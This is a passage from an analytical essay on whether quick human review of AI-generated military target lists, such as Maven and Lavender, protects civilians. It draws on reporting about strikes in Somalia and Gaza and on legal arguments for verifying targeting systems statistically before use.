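Gary Corn, a former deputy legal counsel to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, treats the two cases alike. He told Lyngaas that an investigation into a mistaken strike would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence, "and by extension any AI system" involved. He said AI and humans are both only as good as their data. But he also criticized the Pentagon's current approach, comparing it to sprinting with scissors.

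Bad data will mislead an analyst as easily as a program, so the comparison between them works well there. It is weaker for inferences. If a staff officer says the warehouse holds missiles, the commander can ask what she saw, what else the crates might contain and what would change her mind. If she answers that the trucks always come at night, the commander can ask who else delivers at night, and she may realise that bakeries do. People often describe their own reasoning inaccurately, but the questions still test whether the conclusion is sound. The commander also knows how often the officer has been right before, and the officer knows she will be held accountable for this judgement.

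How far anyone can question a system depends on what it produces. A commander can look at the image behind a doubtful box, but probably can't find out how the software weighed the evidence for a score like Anton's. A language model will answer any question typed into it, and if the answer cites a real report, the user can open it and do a source check. The user can be much less certain that the model's explanation for ranking one target above another describes what actually produced the ranking.

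Engineers can test software in ways they can't test a person. They can run it on 10,000 old images whose contents they know, or change a single input and see whether the output changes. But this takes a test team and a lot of time, so a commander can't do it while reviewing a target.

The comparison with staff work is strongest when an analyst reviews the software's output before the commander sees it, examines the evidence and adopts the conclusion as her own. The commander can then question her as usual. The IDF's reply describes something like this. GZERO Media recounts a less reassuring example from Manson's reporting. An army artillery targeter who was sceptical at first came to trust the system and found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept", with little insight into why it had flagged each target. His experience may not be typical, but a commander who asked him to justify an inference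 would have learned only that the software had made it.

### Different mistakes

Even a quick human review can help if people and programs tend to make different mistakes. Albergotti's sources made this argument about the strike on a school in Minab, saying that AI would probably have caught small changes in satellite images and public online information that human analysts had missed.

Human reviewers have sometimes been better than algorithms at telling objects apart. In an interview with Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*, Manson said that experienced drone screeners could tell a weapon on someone's shoulder from a grocery basket, sometimes from as few as three pixels, which early Maven algorithms couldn't do. Microsoft, one of the contractors, found the finer categories so hard that it settled for two, people and vehicles. Manson stressed that these early failures don't represent today's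 algorithms. Still, a reviewer looking at a box labelled "person" may see at once that the person is a child.

Users can also notice when output gets worse across a whole batch. Soldiers told Probasco's team that they had seen an algorithm perform worse as the weather changed, and had worked with the developers to improve the algorithm.

Older test results give a rough idea of how much combining software and people could add. Bloomberg reported in early 2024 that Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time and soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps 84% of the time. The models have changed since, so these figures are not a guide to current performance. If the misses were unrelated, only 6.4% of the objects (40% of 16%) would have been missed by both. The true overlap was probably larger, because some things are hard for everyone to see. Camouflage, for example, is meant to fool people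 as well as software. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged.

These percentages measure how often people recognise an object that is present, but a reviewer's job is mainly to reject entries that don't belong on the list. A quick look can catch those only if the mistake is visible.

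*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, draws on Manson's book to describe the 2019 US raid in Syria that killed the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven's software detected a vehicle near the village of Barisha that the military's observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor, Barakat, told the US broadcaster NPR that he and two friends were on their way home from work at an olive press. His friends died and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim of civilian harm and never released the results of a second review.

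If Barakat's account is right, the software and the people watching had complementary strengths, as the argument predicts, but the attack was still a mistake. The error was about who was in the vehicle, so a person checking the yellow box would have confirmed that it correctly marked a vehicle.

### Time for the hard cases

Software can also help review indirectly, by taking over work that leaves analysts little time to think. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said in an interview quoted by CSIS that analysts once spent about 97% of their time assembling data and 3% analysing it. In Iraq and Afghanistan, drones sometimes filmed around the clock and nobody watched the footage. Joseph Votel, who led Central Command from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose that his forces often left a lot of information "on the floor" for lack of analysts. Some of that information might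 have shown that a suspected fighter was a civilian.

The benefit depends on what a force does with the time it saves. Cukor probably meant his percentages loosely, but taken literally, they imply that an analyst spends 18 minutes of a ten-hour shift on analysis. If software cuts data gathering to half the shift, the time for analysis rises to five hours, nearly 17 times as much. If the force then handles ten times as many targets, each gets about 1.7 times as much attention as before. If it handles fifty times as many, each gets a third as much as before.

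An anonymous official told Manson that image recognition had made targeting ten times faster and that language models made it five times faster again, which together give the figure of fifty. A force could choose to work faster without attacking more targets, but commanders have mostly described the gain as more targets. Michael Kurilla, the general who oversaw the 2025 bombing of Iran, said at a university event that Lyngaas covered that his command had built a system able to attack more than a thousand targets every 24 hours. Lyngaas adds that more data brought a need for more people to review and approve the targets.

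The army hopes to go even faster. Probasco reports that its leaders hope firing units can make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If a cell of 20 did this, with one person on each decision, each person would have 72 seconds per target. In March 2026, in remarks that Democracy Now! replayed, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said that planning about 1,000 targets for the 2003 Iraq war took 50 to 100 people six months, and that one person had now done the equivalent work for twice as many in two weeks. At 12 hours a day without a break, that is five minutes per target. Sankar was talking about planning, so other people may have spent longer on verification. It would help to know how many people did that work.

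A force that wanted to use the saved hours for hard cases could set a minimum review time for doubtful entries or limit how many entries a reviewer may clear in a shift. Without such a rule, much of the saved time will probably go to producing more targets, since commanders say that is what they want from the software.

### Mistakes without AI

People also kill civilians by mistake when they choose targets without AI, so a fair test would compare the new process with the old one rather than with perfection. Some people who worked on Project Maven say they joined because of such mistakes, and one told Manson that the United States regularly makes mistakes at war.

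The classic case is the US bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade on 7 May 1999, which killed three Chinese journalists. The CIA had meant to propose the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms procurement agency a few hundred metres away. US diplomats told Beijing the following month that an intelligence officer had estimated the agency's position from its street address, using a method too crude for aiming bombs. Reviewers checked several databases, but none had the embassy's current address, although it had moved there in 1996. The CIA's director later told Congress that one officer had doubted the location and tried to raise the alarm but failed to stop the attack. China rejected the US explanation.

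No AI made the mistake in Belgrade. But the case weakens the argument for relying on multiple reviewers, because several people checked the target and their databases all had the same gap.

The more recent example is a US drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, which killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Analysts had followed a white Toyota for about eight hours because they believed its driver, Zemari Ahmadi, was working for Islamic State. He worked for an American aid organisation, and what they took for explosives were probably containers of water. The Air Force's inspector general found no violation of law and blamed the strike on execution errors, confirmation bias and poor communication. The published findings attribute the errors to people rather than software, but US forces had been using Maven's image recognition elsewhere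 since 2017, so Kabul is a less certain example of targeting without AI.

The analysts in Kabul had far more than 20 seconds: they watched eight hours of video of a man running errands. Because they already suspected him, the errands looked suspicious, so the video gave them no independent confirmation.

Both cases show that the old process could fail badly even with several reviewers or a long time to examine the target. But two famous disasters can't show how often it failed, or whether a process with AI fails more or less often. Answering those questions requires counting failures under both processes.

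### Somalia before and after Maven

Shabibi's investigation is the nearest thing to a count. Airwars and The Intercept published it on 18 November 2026, the latter under the title *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. Airwars collects local and official reports of civilian harm from air strikes. Manson had established that Maven's image recognition reached a base in Somalia in December 2017, so Shabibi could compare alleged US strikes in the two years before and after that date. The figures below come from the summary in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), except for the last row, which is calculated by division.

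| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Minimum deaths more than tripled, mainly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The other 19 or so deaths reflect a higher toll per strike, and a few very deadly attacks could account for them. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, but "1 in 7" of 64 strikes is only about nine, and with numbers this small the increase could easily be due to chance.

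Other things changed as well. In March 2017 President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as "areas of active hostilities", though the White House would not confirm this. The Intercept (2020) explained that the designation removed a rule requiring near certainty that a strike would not hurt noncombatants. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and made more use of private contractors. Amnesty International counted at least 35 US strikes in 2017 and 47 in 2018, and the Mail & Guardian linked these figures to the looser rules. So the campaign was already growing before Maven arrived, and about nine months of Shabibi's "before" period fall under the new rules.

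The counts are disputed. US Africa Command has acknowledged six civilian deaths in all its years of operations in Somalia, while Airwars puts the possible total as high as 170, according to Al Jazeera's *ماذا حدث في جمامي؟*, which cites the Guardian. The Pentagon also rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so some of the 153 may not have involved Maven. The Intercept's article acknowledges that this makes it nearly impossible to draw significant conclusions about AI's part in the harm.

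The investigation makes the more limited claim that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That is fair, and it is a problem for people who say that it did. A Palantir spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". The Somali figures don't support this, but they don't refute it either, because the strike rules changed at almost the same time and the software was an early version. According to Manson, the first models sometimes detected fewer than 10% of objects correctly in unfamiliar terrain, though she doesn't apply that figure to Somalia.

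The figures cannot isolate the effect of human review, because people approved the strikes in both periods. The totals could look the same whether reviewers in 2018 were rejecting most of Maven's bad detections or accepting nearly everything. To tell which, an investigator would need the military's record of what the software proposed, what the reviewer did with each proposal and who turned out to be at the target.

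## The case that quick review is approval in name only

Records of that kind are not public, so critics of quick review rely on what reviewers have told journalists and on an argument about what a commander can learn from an approval. Suppose a reviewer spends 20 seconds on Anton's entry and 20 seconds on a real fighter's, and approves both because nothing looks odd. The reviewer could have rejected either entry, but would have approved each one whether or not it was correct. A commander who learns that a human approved them therefore knows no more about either man than before.

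The most detailed testimony about how real reviews work comes from an April 2024 investigation by +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language sister publication, Local Call. It is based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who served in the Gaza war and said they had first-hand involvement with AI targeting.

### What the officers said about Lavender

In earlier wars, the officers said, the Israeli military used the term "human target" only for senior militants, whom it could bomb at home even with civilians around. To propose one, an officer had to cross-check the evidence that the man was senior, find his address and contact details, and learn when he was at home. Staff could do this because the list had only a few dozen names. After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, the military made every member of Hamas's armed wing a human target, whatever his rank, and the list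 grew to tens of thousands of names.

Lavender rated almost all of Gaza's 2.3 million residents from 1 to 100. At its peak it marked about 37,000 people, most of them as junior militants. A senior officer whom the magazine calls B. said the number changed constantly with the threshold. When the military defined "Hamas operative" more broadly, he said, the system began to propose police officers and civil defence workers as targets.

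At first Lavender was only an auxiliary tool. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred of its selections by hand and found that it had correctly identified affiliation with Hamas in 90% of them. The military then approved its lists for general use. From that point, the sources said, officers had to treat Lavender's selections more or less as orders. They did not have to ask why it had selected someone or examine the raw intelligence. Before an attack on a suspected junior militant's home, the only thing they had to check about the entry itself was that the person was male. The armed wings have no women, so a woman on the list was probably a mistake.

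B. made this check by voice. He said he spent 20 seconds on each target, did dozens a day, and had "zero added value as a human" apart from stamping his approval. He and his colleagues did fuller checks at first, but dropped them as Lavender kept getting it right. Someone still had to consider the expected harm to civilians, but that step assumes the man is a member, and two sources said it relied on a fixed allowance of civilian deaths for each junior militant.

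These claims do not all have the same support, and the magazine often attributes a point to "sources" without giving a number.

| Claim | Who made it | Israeli military's position |
|---|---|---|
| About 37,000 people marked at the peak | Four officers | The database is not a list of operatives confirmed for attack |
| A rating from 1 to 100 for almost everyone | Officers, number not given | It does not use AI to identify militants or predict who is one |
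| 20 seconds per entry | B. alone | Analysts must examine each target independently |
| Sex the only required check, with no duty to look at raw intelligence | Officers, number not given, including B. | The same |
| About 10% of entries wrong | Officers, number not given, including B. | No specific answer in its reply to the Guardian |
| Up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths allowed per junior militant | Two officers, one for each figure | It assesses each strike individually |

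The 20-second figure is the best known but has the least support. The claim that officers were not required to look at the raw intelligence is better supported. It also matters more, because even if B. had spent two minutes on each voice, he would still have been checking only whether it was a man's.

### Which mistakes a voice can reveal

Checking the target's sex works well for catching one kind of mistake, a phone that has ended up with a woman. One source said people in Gaza changed phones all the time during the war, lost them, or gave them to a friend or a wife. If Anton had given his phone to his sister instead of Marek, a reviewer would have heard her voice and rejected the entry.

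Checking that the target is male misses cases where the phone has passed to a son, an older brother or a male stranger. B. said such cases made up most of Lavender's mistakes. He may well be right, but the check had already removed the cases where a woman had the phone, so he would have had that impression even if he were wrong.

Many other mistakes don't involve who holds the phone, and listening for a male voice doesn't catch them. A male police officer, a militant's male relative and a man who shares a fighter's name and nickname would all pass that check. So would a 16-year-old boy, and one source said that Lavender marked some minors. Another source asked whether someone who had left Hamas, or who helped it in various ways without a salary, should count as an operative, and a reviewer can't settle that by listening to his voice.

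If 10% of 37,000 entries were wrong, 3,700 people would be listed by mistake. Suppose, as a guess, that a woman was using the phone in a quarter of those cases, and that the reviewers rejected all of them and nobody else. That would remove 925 wrong entries and leave 2,775, so the error share would fall from 10% to about 7.7%. Checking the whole list would take about 206 hours, or 13 minutes for each wrong entry removed. This is a quick and useful first filter, but according to the officers, no other check followed it.

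A filter this weak can also make the system look better than it is. In the same example, reviewers would reject one entry in 40, so Lavender would seem to them to be right 97.5% of the time. They would learn of the other mistakes only if someone found out afterwards who had died. RUSI notes that, according to the magazine, the military had stopped doing damage assessments for junior militants. B. and his colleagues may have believed from experience that Lavender was reliable because they never learned of most of its mistakes.

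### The denial and the later evidence

The Israeli military rejects this account. In its reply to the Guardian, the IDF also denied having a policy of killing people at home by the tens of thousands. Elliott observes, however, that it does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. Four days after the investigation appeared, military spokesman Nadav Shoshani defended using Lavender to collect and analyse information about alleged Hamas targets (UPI, 2024). In a longer explanation published in June 2024 and summarised in *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026), the military again described Lavender as a database and stressed that being in it did not by itself make someone a lawful target.

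The two sides mostly disagree about what an analyst had to do once Lavender produced a name. Both may be describing something real, since a standing directive could require an independent examination while a unit under pressure skips it. But the officers said the military had formally approved skipping it. The orders in force in late October 2023 would show who is right.

+972 Magazine had shared the officers' accounts with the Guardian (Fortune, 2024), so the newspaper's coverage at the time was not quite a second source. Human Rights Watch independently confirmed that the Israeli military uses a tool that works as Where's Daddy? reportedly does. It had no access to Lavender, and it could not document when and where the military used any of these tools or what other intelligence that staff combined with them. In December 2024 the New York Times, after its own interviews with soldiers and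 officials, reported that an order on the first day of the war had let officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike, which supports what +972 Magazine's sources said about civilian deaths. Neither finding shows how long a reviewer spent on an entry.

The 90% figure is also unconfirmed. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* points out that it comes from the officers' description of an internal check and that no independent body has audited it.

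Human Rights Watch found support for the scoring in the Israeli officer's 2023 lecture. In footage that +972 Magazine obtained, he said that his staff "rank the results and determine the threshold" and that people make the final decisions. His account of the ranking is hard to reconcile with the military's statement that it does not use AI to predict whether someone is a terrorist, unless the tool he described was a different one or the military had stopped using it.

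### The American evidence

The closest American counterpart to B. is the army artillery targeter Katrina Manson describes. He was sceptical at first, but like B., he became less careful after he came to trust the system, and he found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept". GZERO Media reports Manson's broader view that commanders still make the final call, but the process has become so fast that the ability to cross-check is eroding.

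This is a secondhand account of one unnamed man's experience. It is also unclear whether his clicks approved attacks or only passed possible targets to someone else for a closer look. Passing them on is less alarming but still risky, because the next person would receive entries that a human had apparently already checked.

In July 2026 Airwars and the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, released an explainer called *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*. It follows an invented army as it watches a town in a neighbouring country. The army's software scans satellite images for changes and flags twelve sites in a month, including a disused community centre where unmarked trucks come and go. The story follows the attack through six stages, from data collection to the assessment after the strike, to show how a mistake in one program can become the next program's input. Airwars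 calls the story fictional and simplified, though it says militaries already use the technology. *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain* is useful for showing how an error could reach a reviewer, but it provides no evidence of how often reviewers approve one.

In principle, a decision support system differs from an autonomous weapon because a human chooses the target. In the Democracy Now! interview *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, Heidy Khlaaf, AI Now's chief AI scientist, argued that this difference is superficial in practice because people under time pressure tend to accept a program's recommendation without corroborating it. She also said that it is often very difficult to understand why an AI system made a particular recommendation.

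One of Khlaaf's examples supports both sides. Israeli software that translated intercepted Arabic mistook a word meaning "payment" for a weapons term, which could put people discussing money on a target list. A human caught the mistake, but Khlaaf argues that people short of time often won't double-check. The Associated Press, which first reported the case in 2025, partly supports her. The officer who described the case said that the person assigned to verify the translation missed the error at first, and that he noticed it himself only because he happened to be there.

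Anna Mysyshyn testified in September 2026 at *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, a hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the US House of Representatives. She concluded from such cases that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". A record that someone pressed the button shows who was responsible at that moment, but not what was on the screen, whether the person could have found the mistake, or what would have happened if they had refused.

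### Three causes of a rubber stamp

Critics often attribute all of this to speed. RUSI thinks hurried reviews probably result from a mixture of automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite contrary evidence), pressure to approve many targets, and fatigue. Experiments can test for automation bias. Critics also describe reviewers who have too little time, too little information, or too little authority or incentive to refuse, and each of these problems needs a different remedy.

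B.'s own numbers suggest that lack of time, though the most visible constraint, was not what limited him. Ninety voice checks a day at 20 seconds each take half an hour. He must have had other work, and he said the rule existed to save time and produce targets in bulk, but he could still have spent longer on some of the checks. He appears to have stopped at 20 seconds because he had done what the protocol required.

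The information available was a separate problem. A reviewer who sees a name, a rating above the threshold and a short recording has nothing to check the rating against. Human Rights Watch argues that people who use such tools should be able to see how the software produced an output and from which data. RUSI sets a similar standard for the analyst and the commander. It adds that other intelligence, such as a human source, should corroborate an identification unless the system's certainty is close to 100%, and perhaps even then.

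In July 2026 three House members from both parties introduced the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act, which would make part of that a legal requirement. According to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026), the bill would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for any intentionally lethal use of an AI-enabled weapon. B.'s stamp would arguably satisfy that. But the bill would also require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source, which is much more demanding. Even so, the phone company's register is a non-AI source, and it lists Marek's phone under Anton's name. A stricter rule would require a source the system had not already used.

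The third condition, authority and incentive, is about what happens to a reviewer who says no. B. described superiors who shouted for more targets and lowered the threshold on days when too few people were above it. Another source, a fairly junior officer, said that when the pace of attacks dropped, he added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative. This could put them all at risk, and he later came to see it as a serious decision.

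The officers' accounts differ on how much rejecting a target mattered. C. said the targets never ended, and that if an attack fell through, the staff moved on to the next of another 36,000. By his account, the military would have lost almost nothing by rejecting an entry, whereas by B.'s, a rejection left a gap that superiors would notice. The two may be describing different weeks or different units.

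Some of the sources thought the light review was justified. One said that verifying a senior commander was worth an intelligence officer's time but verifying a junior militant was not, and that in war the military had to accept the risk of attacking someone by mistake. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. That is a serious argument for relying on Lavender, since angry reviewers can make bad lists too, but it gives no reason to think that the man listening to the voice was checking Lavender's work.

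The distinction between senior and junior targets also suggests that the military could verify people more thoroughly when it chose to. If so, the quick review was a policy rather than a lapse by tired analysts, and telling reviewers to concentrate harder would have changed little.

### What more time would change

If a military gave its reviewers 20 minutes for each entry instead of 20 seconds, a list of 37,000 would take about 12,300 hours to review. 100 reviewers working eight-hour days could finish it in a little over two weeks. A large army could do this if it wanted to, so time is probably the easiest of the three shortages to fix.

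How much the extra time would help depends on what the reviewer can open. With access to the recorded calls, 20 minutes could be enough to save Anton, because one of the callers would eventually say "Marek" or ask when the generator would be ready. If the screen shows only a name, a score and a few seconds of audio, the reviewer will learn nothing more by spending 20 minutes instead of 20 seconds. If it also shows the call logs but not the calls, the extra time may do some harm, because the logs all seem to confirm the entry.

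More time would help even less with a reviewer's lack of authority. A reviewer who has heard the name "Marek" has to reject an entry that her superiors treat as an order, on a day when they want more targets. She might reject it, or she might note her doubt and approve it. The CIA officer who questioned the location of the supposed arms agency in Belgrade had enough time and information to suspect a mistake, but could not stop the attack.

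The shortages also interact. Giving reviewers the recordings achieves very little if they don't have time to listen to them. Where superiors count approvals per shift, reviewers will probably not use all the time they have. A force might change that by asking for a written reason for approvals as well as rejections, or by letting reviewers who have doubts send an entry back without having to prove it wrong.

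### How common is this kind of review?

Defenders of human review can fairly reply that this evidence is only a few accounts. The 20-second figure came from one officer, and a journalist reported the clicks of one targeter. People who talk to reporters may not be typical of their colleagues. The Lavender account mainly concerns suspected junior militants in the first weeks of one war, and RUSI says Israeli procedures are believed to differ between sectors and commanders in Gaza. Nobody can tell from these accounts what share of reviews, in Israel or elsewhere, are approvals in name only.

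The reply works better against the American story than against the Israeli one. The American targeter described his own habit, which is little evidence of how his colleagues worked. The Israeli officers said the military approved Lavender's lists with a check of the target's sex as the only requirement. If so, that rule applied to everyone who handled those entries, and it matters less how many of them came forward. Some of the officers defended the practice, which makes their account more credible, since they had no obvious reason to make it sound worse than it was. But the officers are unnamed, and the military denies their account of the rule.

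RUSI thinks the large number of targets Israel struck makes a thorough human analysis of each one less likely. That is reasonable, but it has the same weaknesses as Elliott's estimate about lawyers.

Even the US military may struggle to produce better figures. Airwars and The Independent investigated the death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student whom a US airstrike killed in Iraq in February 2024. A senior US official said at the time that the strikes had used AI targeting. The military later accepted that it had killed al-Rawi unintentionally. But when the reporters asked about AI, a spokesperson said the military had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in specific strikes. If that is true, the military cannot count how often its reviewers have approved a wrong AI proposal, and its assurances about human review, like the critics' stories, lack statistical support.

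## The case for verifying the system before it produces a list

Anton's reviewer could not see the weights, the training data or the threshold, and a longer shift would not have changed that. Months earlier, the people who built the system had access to all of them and no queue of entries waiting. Some lawyers and legislators therefore want most of the checking to happen before a list exists.

Wolf makes the main legal version of this argument in a 2025 article in the *Israel Law Review*. He observes that lawyers writing about these systems have focused on the human operator's time, knowledge and biases, and he looks for other ways to keep a force from attacking civilians by mistake. He uses invented numbers, so the article can show where a check is possible but not how well it would work in a real army.

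### From legal category to location

Wolf divides the process into stages and argues that the duty to verify applies to all of them, because a mistake at any stage can kill a civilian. The first is legal qualification, when a force decides whom or what it may attack. This decision can cover a single bridge or a whole class, such as the active members of an armed group. For example, when US forces declare a group hostile, soldiers may fire on its members as soon as they positively identify them.

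A mistake in defining the class affects every entry. If the definition of the armed group includes ordinary police officers, software can apply it perfectly and still propose thousands of civilians as targets. A lawyer can check a written definition in an afternoon, but a reviewer who receives the entries months later can't correct the mistake by examining each entry more closely. Wolf sees little sign so far that states use AI to define the class.

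The force must then choose a method for sorting people into members and non-members. Wolf imagines a slow method that uses only humans and a faster one that uses software. He assumes that the slow one makes fewer mistakes, but stresses that software need not be worse. Under that assumption, choosing the slow method would be a precaution, though the force would clear fewer names. A force could find out which method makes fewer mistakes by trying both on the same few hundred cases whose answers it already knows.

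Wolf considers choosing the features one of the most important stages. Some features are themselves the legal reason for an attack, such as carrying munitions for an armed group when the law allows a force to attack people for doing so. Others are proxies, which only correlate with the legal reason. A soldier's uniform is a proxy because the soldier is a target for belonging to the enemy's forces, not for his clothes. It is usually a very good proxy if the enemy requires its soldiers to wear it and civilians don't wear it.

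Many armed groups wear no uniform, so a system must rely on weak proxies like those in Anton's entry. Features a camera can see may be no better. In The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026), Jessica Dorsey, a professor of international law at Utrecht University, objected to the American use of "military age male" as a criterion. She added that software might look for people carrying weapons, which is not enough to justify killing someone either. In many places, farmers and shopkeepers own rifles.

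Before the system goes into use, a reviewer can estimate how many civilians share the features it uses to identify targets by checking a population in which it is known who is a civilian. Wolf treats measuring the false positive rate as the first precaution, because without it nobody can judge whether further precautions are worth taking.

At the classification stage, the software applies the features and a human confirms or rejects the result. Wolf separates two faults at this stage. The software may work as designed and still flag a civilian who has all the features, or it may malfunction and flag someone who doesn't have them. Engineers can fix a malfunction without changing the features. Anton's case doesn't fit either fault very well, because the software read the records correctly but the records named the wrong man. The framework covers out-of-date data less fully than badly chosen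 features.

Finally, the force has to find the person. It might classify him by his phone records, identify him with a surveillance camera and locate him by triangulating his phone, and each step has its own error rate. Someone must decide how closely a face on camera has to match the stored picture. For a program like Where's Daddy?, Wolf asks how often it reports that the target has reached home when he hasn't.

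These errors compound. If classification and identification are each right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent, both will be right in only 81% of cases. A commander who has heard "90%" twice may not realise that almost one attack in five is based on a mistake, although some of the people misidentified will, by chance, be lawful targets.

### The people just above the threshold

Somebody also has to decide how many of the features are enough to flag someone. In Wolf's example of a strict threshold, 99% of the people flagged belong to the group, but the system misses half of the group's members. If the group has 1,000 members, the system finds 500 of them and also flags about five civilians.

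Now suppose the force lowers the threshold, so that the system flags 800 members, who make up 90% of the list. The other 10%, about 89 people, are civilians, and a commander might accept that to find 300 more members. But the lower threshold added 384 people to the list, and 84 of them, or 22%, are civilians.

If Lavender's operators did lower the required rating on days when the system produced too few targets, as the Israeli officer said, the entries they gained were probably the least reliable on the list. An average error rate for the whole list wouldn't show this, and neither would a test carried out before the change. Whoever approves a lower threshold therefore needs the error rate for the added entries alone. The reviewer can't supply it, because an entry rated 86 looks much like one rated 91.

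### Leaving something for the human to check

Wolf wants to keep the reviewer. One precaution he considers is giving reviewers "human applicable classification features", which are traits that a person can test and the system has not used. With Lavender, reviewers reportedly listened for a man's voice. That was a weak check, but a force could design a better one. Anton's reviewer might have had to compare the caller's voice with a prewar recording of Anton, or confirm that Anton and the phone had been in the same place on a given day.

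The value of such a check depends on the share of entries that are wrong. Suppose a reviewer spends five minutes on each entry and catches half of the wrong ones. Reviewing 1,000 entries takes about 83 hours. If 20% of the entries are wrong, the reviewer removes 100 of them, or one for every 50 minutes of work. If only 1% are wrong, the reviewer removes five, or one for every nearly 17 hours of work. Wolf reasons the same way and adds that the reviewer will also reject some real targets, which counts as a military disadvantage.

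Such checks leave designers with an awkward choice, because the reviewer can no longer test the score against any source they add to it. A force that wants an independent human check may have to withhold a source from the software and accept a slightly worse list. This follows from Wolf's proposal, though he doesn't recommend it.

### What "feasible" requires

Article 57 requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target, which is less than everything possible. On Wolf's reading, a precaution is feasible when its humanitarian benefit outweighs its military disadvantage. The benefit is mainly the number of civilians it spares. The disadvantage may be delay, extra staff, more danger to the force's own troops or a greater chance that the target escapes. He notes that this is not the test lawyers apply to expected civilian harm in an attack. The benefit and the disadvantage need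 not be proportionate, but someone has to decide which outweighs the other.

Halving a system's errors may be mandatory for one force and optional for another. Wolf compares a system that wrongly flags 20 people in every 100 with one that wrongly flags one in 100. Halving the first rate spares far more people, so it is much harder to justify refusing the same delay to achieve it.

Cost is only a limited excuse. A state can't justify deliberately attacking civilians by arguing that sparing them was too expensive. An attack that goes ahead without a precaution must still respect the basic rules on distinguishing civilians and on proportionality. If a system's error share is extremely high and the reviewers don't correct the errors, Wolf thinks using it may amount to an indiscriminate attack, which is unlawful however much a better system would have cost.

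The harder dispute is about time. A force that attacks 1,000 targets a day has very little time for each, but it may have chosen that pace. Wolf counts delay as a military disadvantage but doesn't settle whether a force can use a shortage of time it created as an excuse.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes the laws of war, interpreted "feasible" fairly strictly in its 1987 commentary on the Protocol. Some delegations at the negotiations had wanted the word to cover every circumstance relevant to the success of military operations. The ICRC considered this too broad, because a force could neglect its duties to civilians by invoking success in general. It expected an attacker to take the necessary steps to identify targets in good time. In a later paper on AI, which Wolf also cites, the ICRC argued for decisions at human speed rather than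 machine speed.

The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* gives commanders more discretion, allowing them to treat a precaution as infeasible if it would increase the risk of mission failure or of harm to their own troops. A commander could argue on that basis that speed is necessary, because if a slower campaign leaves the enemy's missile launchers working for another week, the missiles may kill soldiers and civilians on the commander's own side. Lyngaas reports a similar argument, that whoever completes decision cycles fastest has the advantage, and notes that the law sets no explicit limits on where in the kill chain a force may use AI. Gary Corn told him that the question was how fast a force chooses to run with scissors, "or can afford not to", which leaves open whether speed is a choice or a necessity.

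The commander's argument is convincing for a launcher that has just come out of a tunnel, but much less so for a building that has stood in the same place for ten years. Article 57 also binds planners, and a planner who sets the number of targets for each day is making a decision about verification. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) cites a sworn Pentagon declaration that work involving the chatbot Grok helped deliver more than 2,000 munitions to 2,000 targets in 96 hours during the war with Iran. The United States and Israel had chosen the day of the first strikes, so they could have used the weeks before it to verify at least the fixed targets.

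No court has settled how far a force may use this time pressure as a justification. The ICRC's commentary is influential but not binding, and the manual is not binding outside the Pentagon.

### Examining a sample in depth

A force can't spend a day investigating each of 37,000 entries, but it can do so for a random sample of 300, using informants, drone time and old recordings. It can then use the results to estimate what share of the whole list is wrong.

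The estimate is only approximate. If analysts examine 100 entries and find 10 wrong, the true share of wrong entries could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 18%. If the true share were just below 5%, a sample of 100 would contain ten or more errors only about once in 40 tries, and ten or fewer errors would be about as rare if the share were near 18%. On a list of 37,000, that range is about 1,850 to 6,660 wrong entries.

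Finding no errors in a sample doesn't prove that the list has none. If 1% of the entries are wrong, a random sample of 300 still has about a 5% chance (0.99^300) of containing no errors. A clean sample of that size therefore makes an error rate above 1% unlikely, but 1% of a list of 37,000 is still 370 people.

The table assumes eight hours of work on each entry.

| Entries examined | Found wrong | Plausible true error share | Work |
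|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | About 5% to 18% | 800 hours |
| 300 | 30 | About 7% to 14% | 2,400 hours |
| 1,000 | 100 | About 8% to 12% | 8,000 hours |
| 300 | 0 | Up to about 1% | 2,400 hours |

Thirty analysts could examine a random sample of 300 entries in ten working days. A sample of that size gives almost as good an estimate for a list of 37,000 entries as for one of 3,700, which makes sampling attractive for lists too long to review in full.

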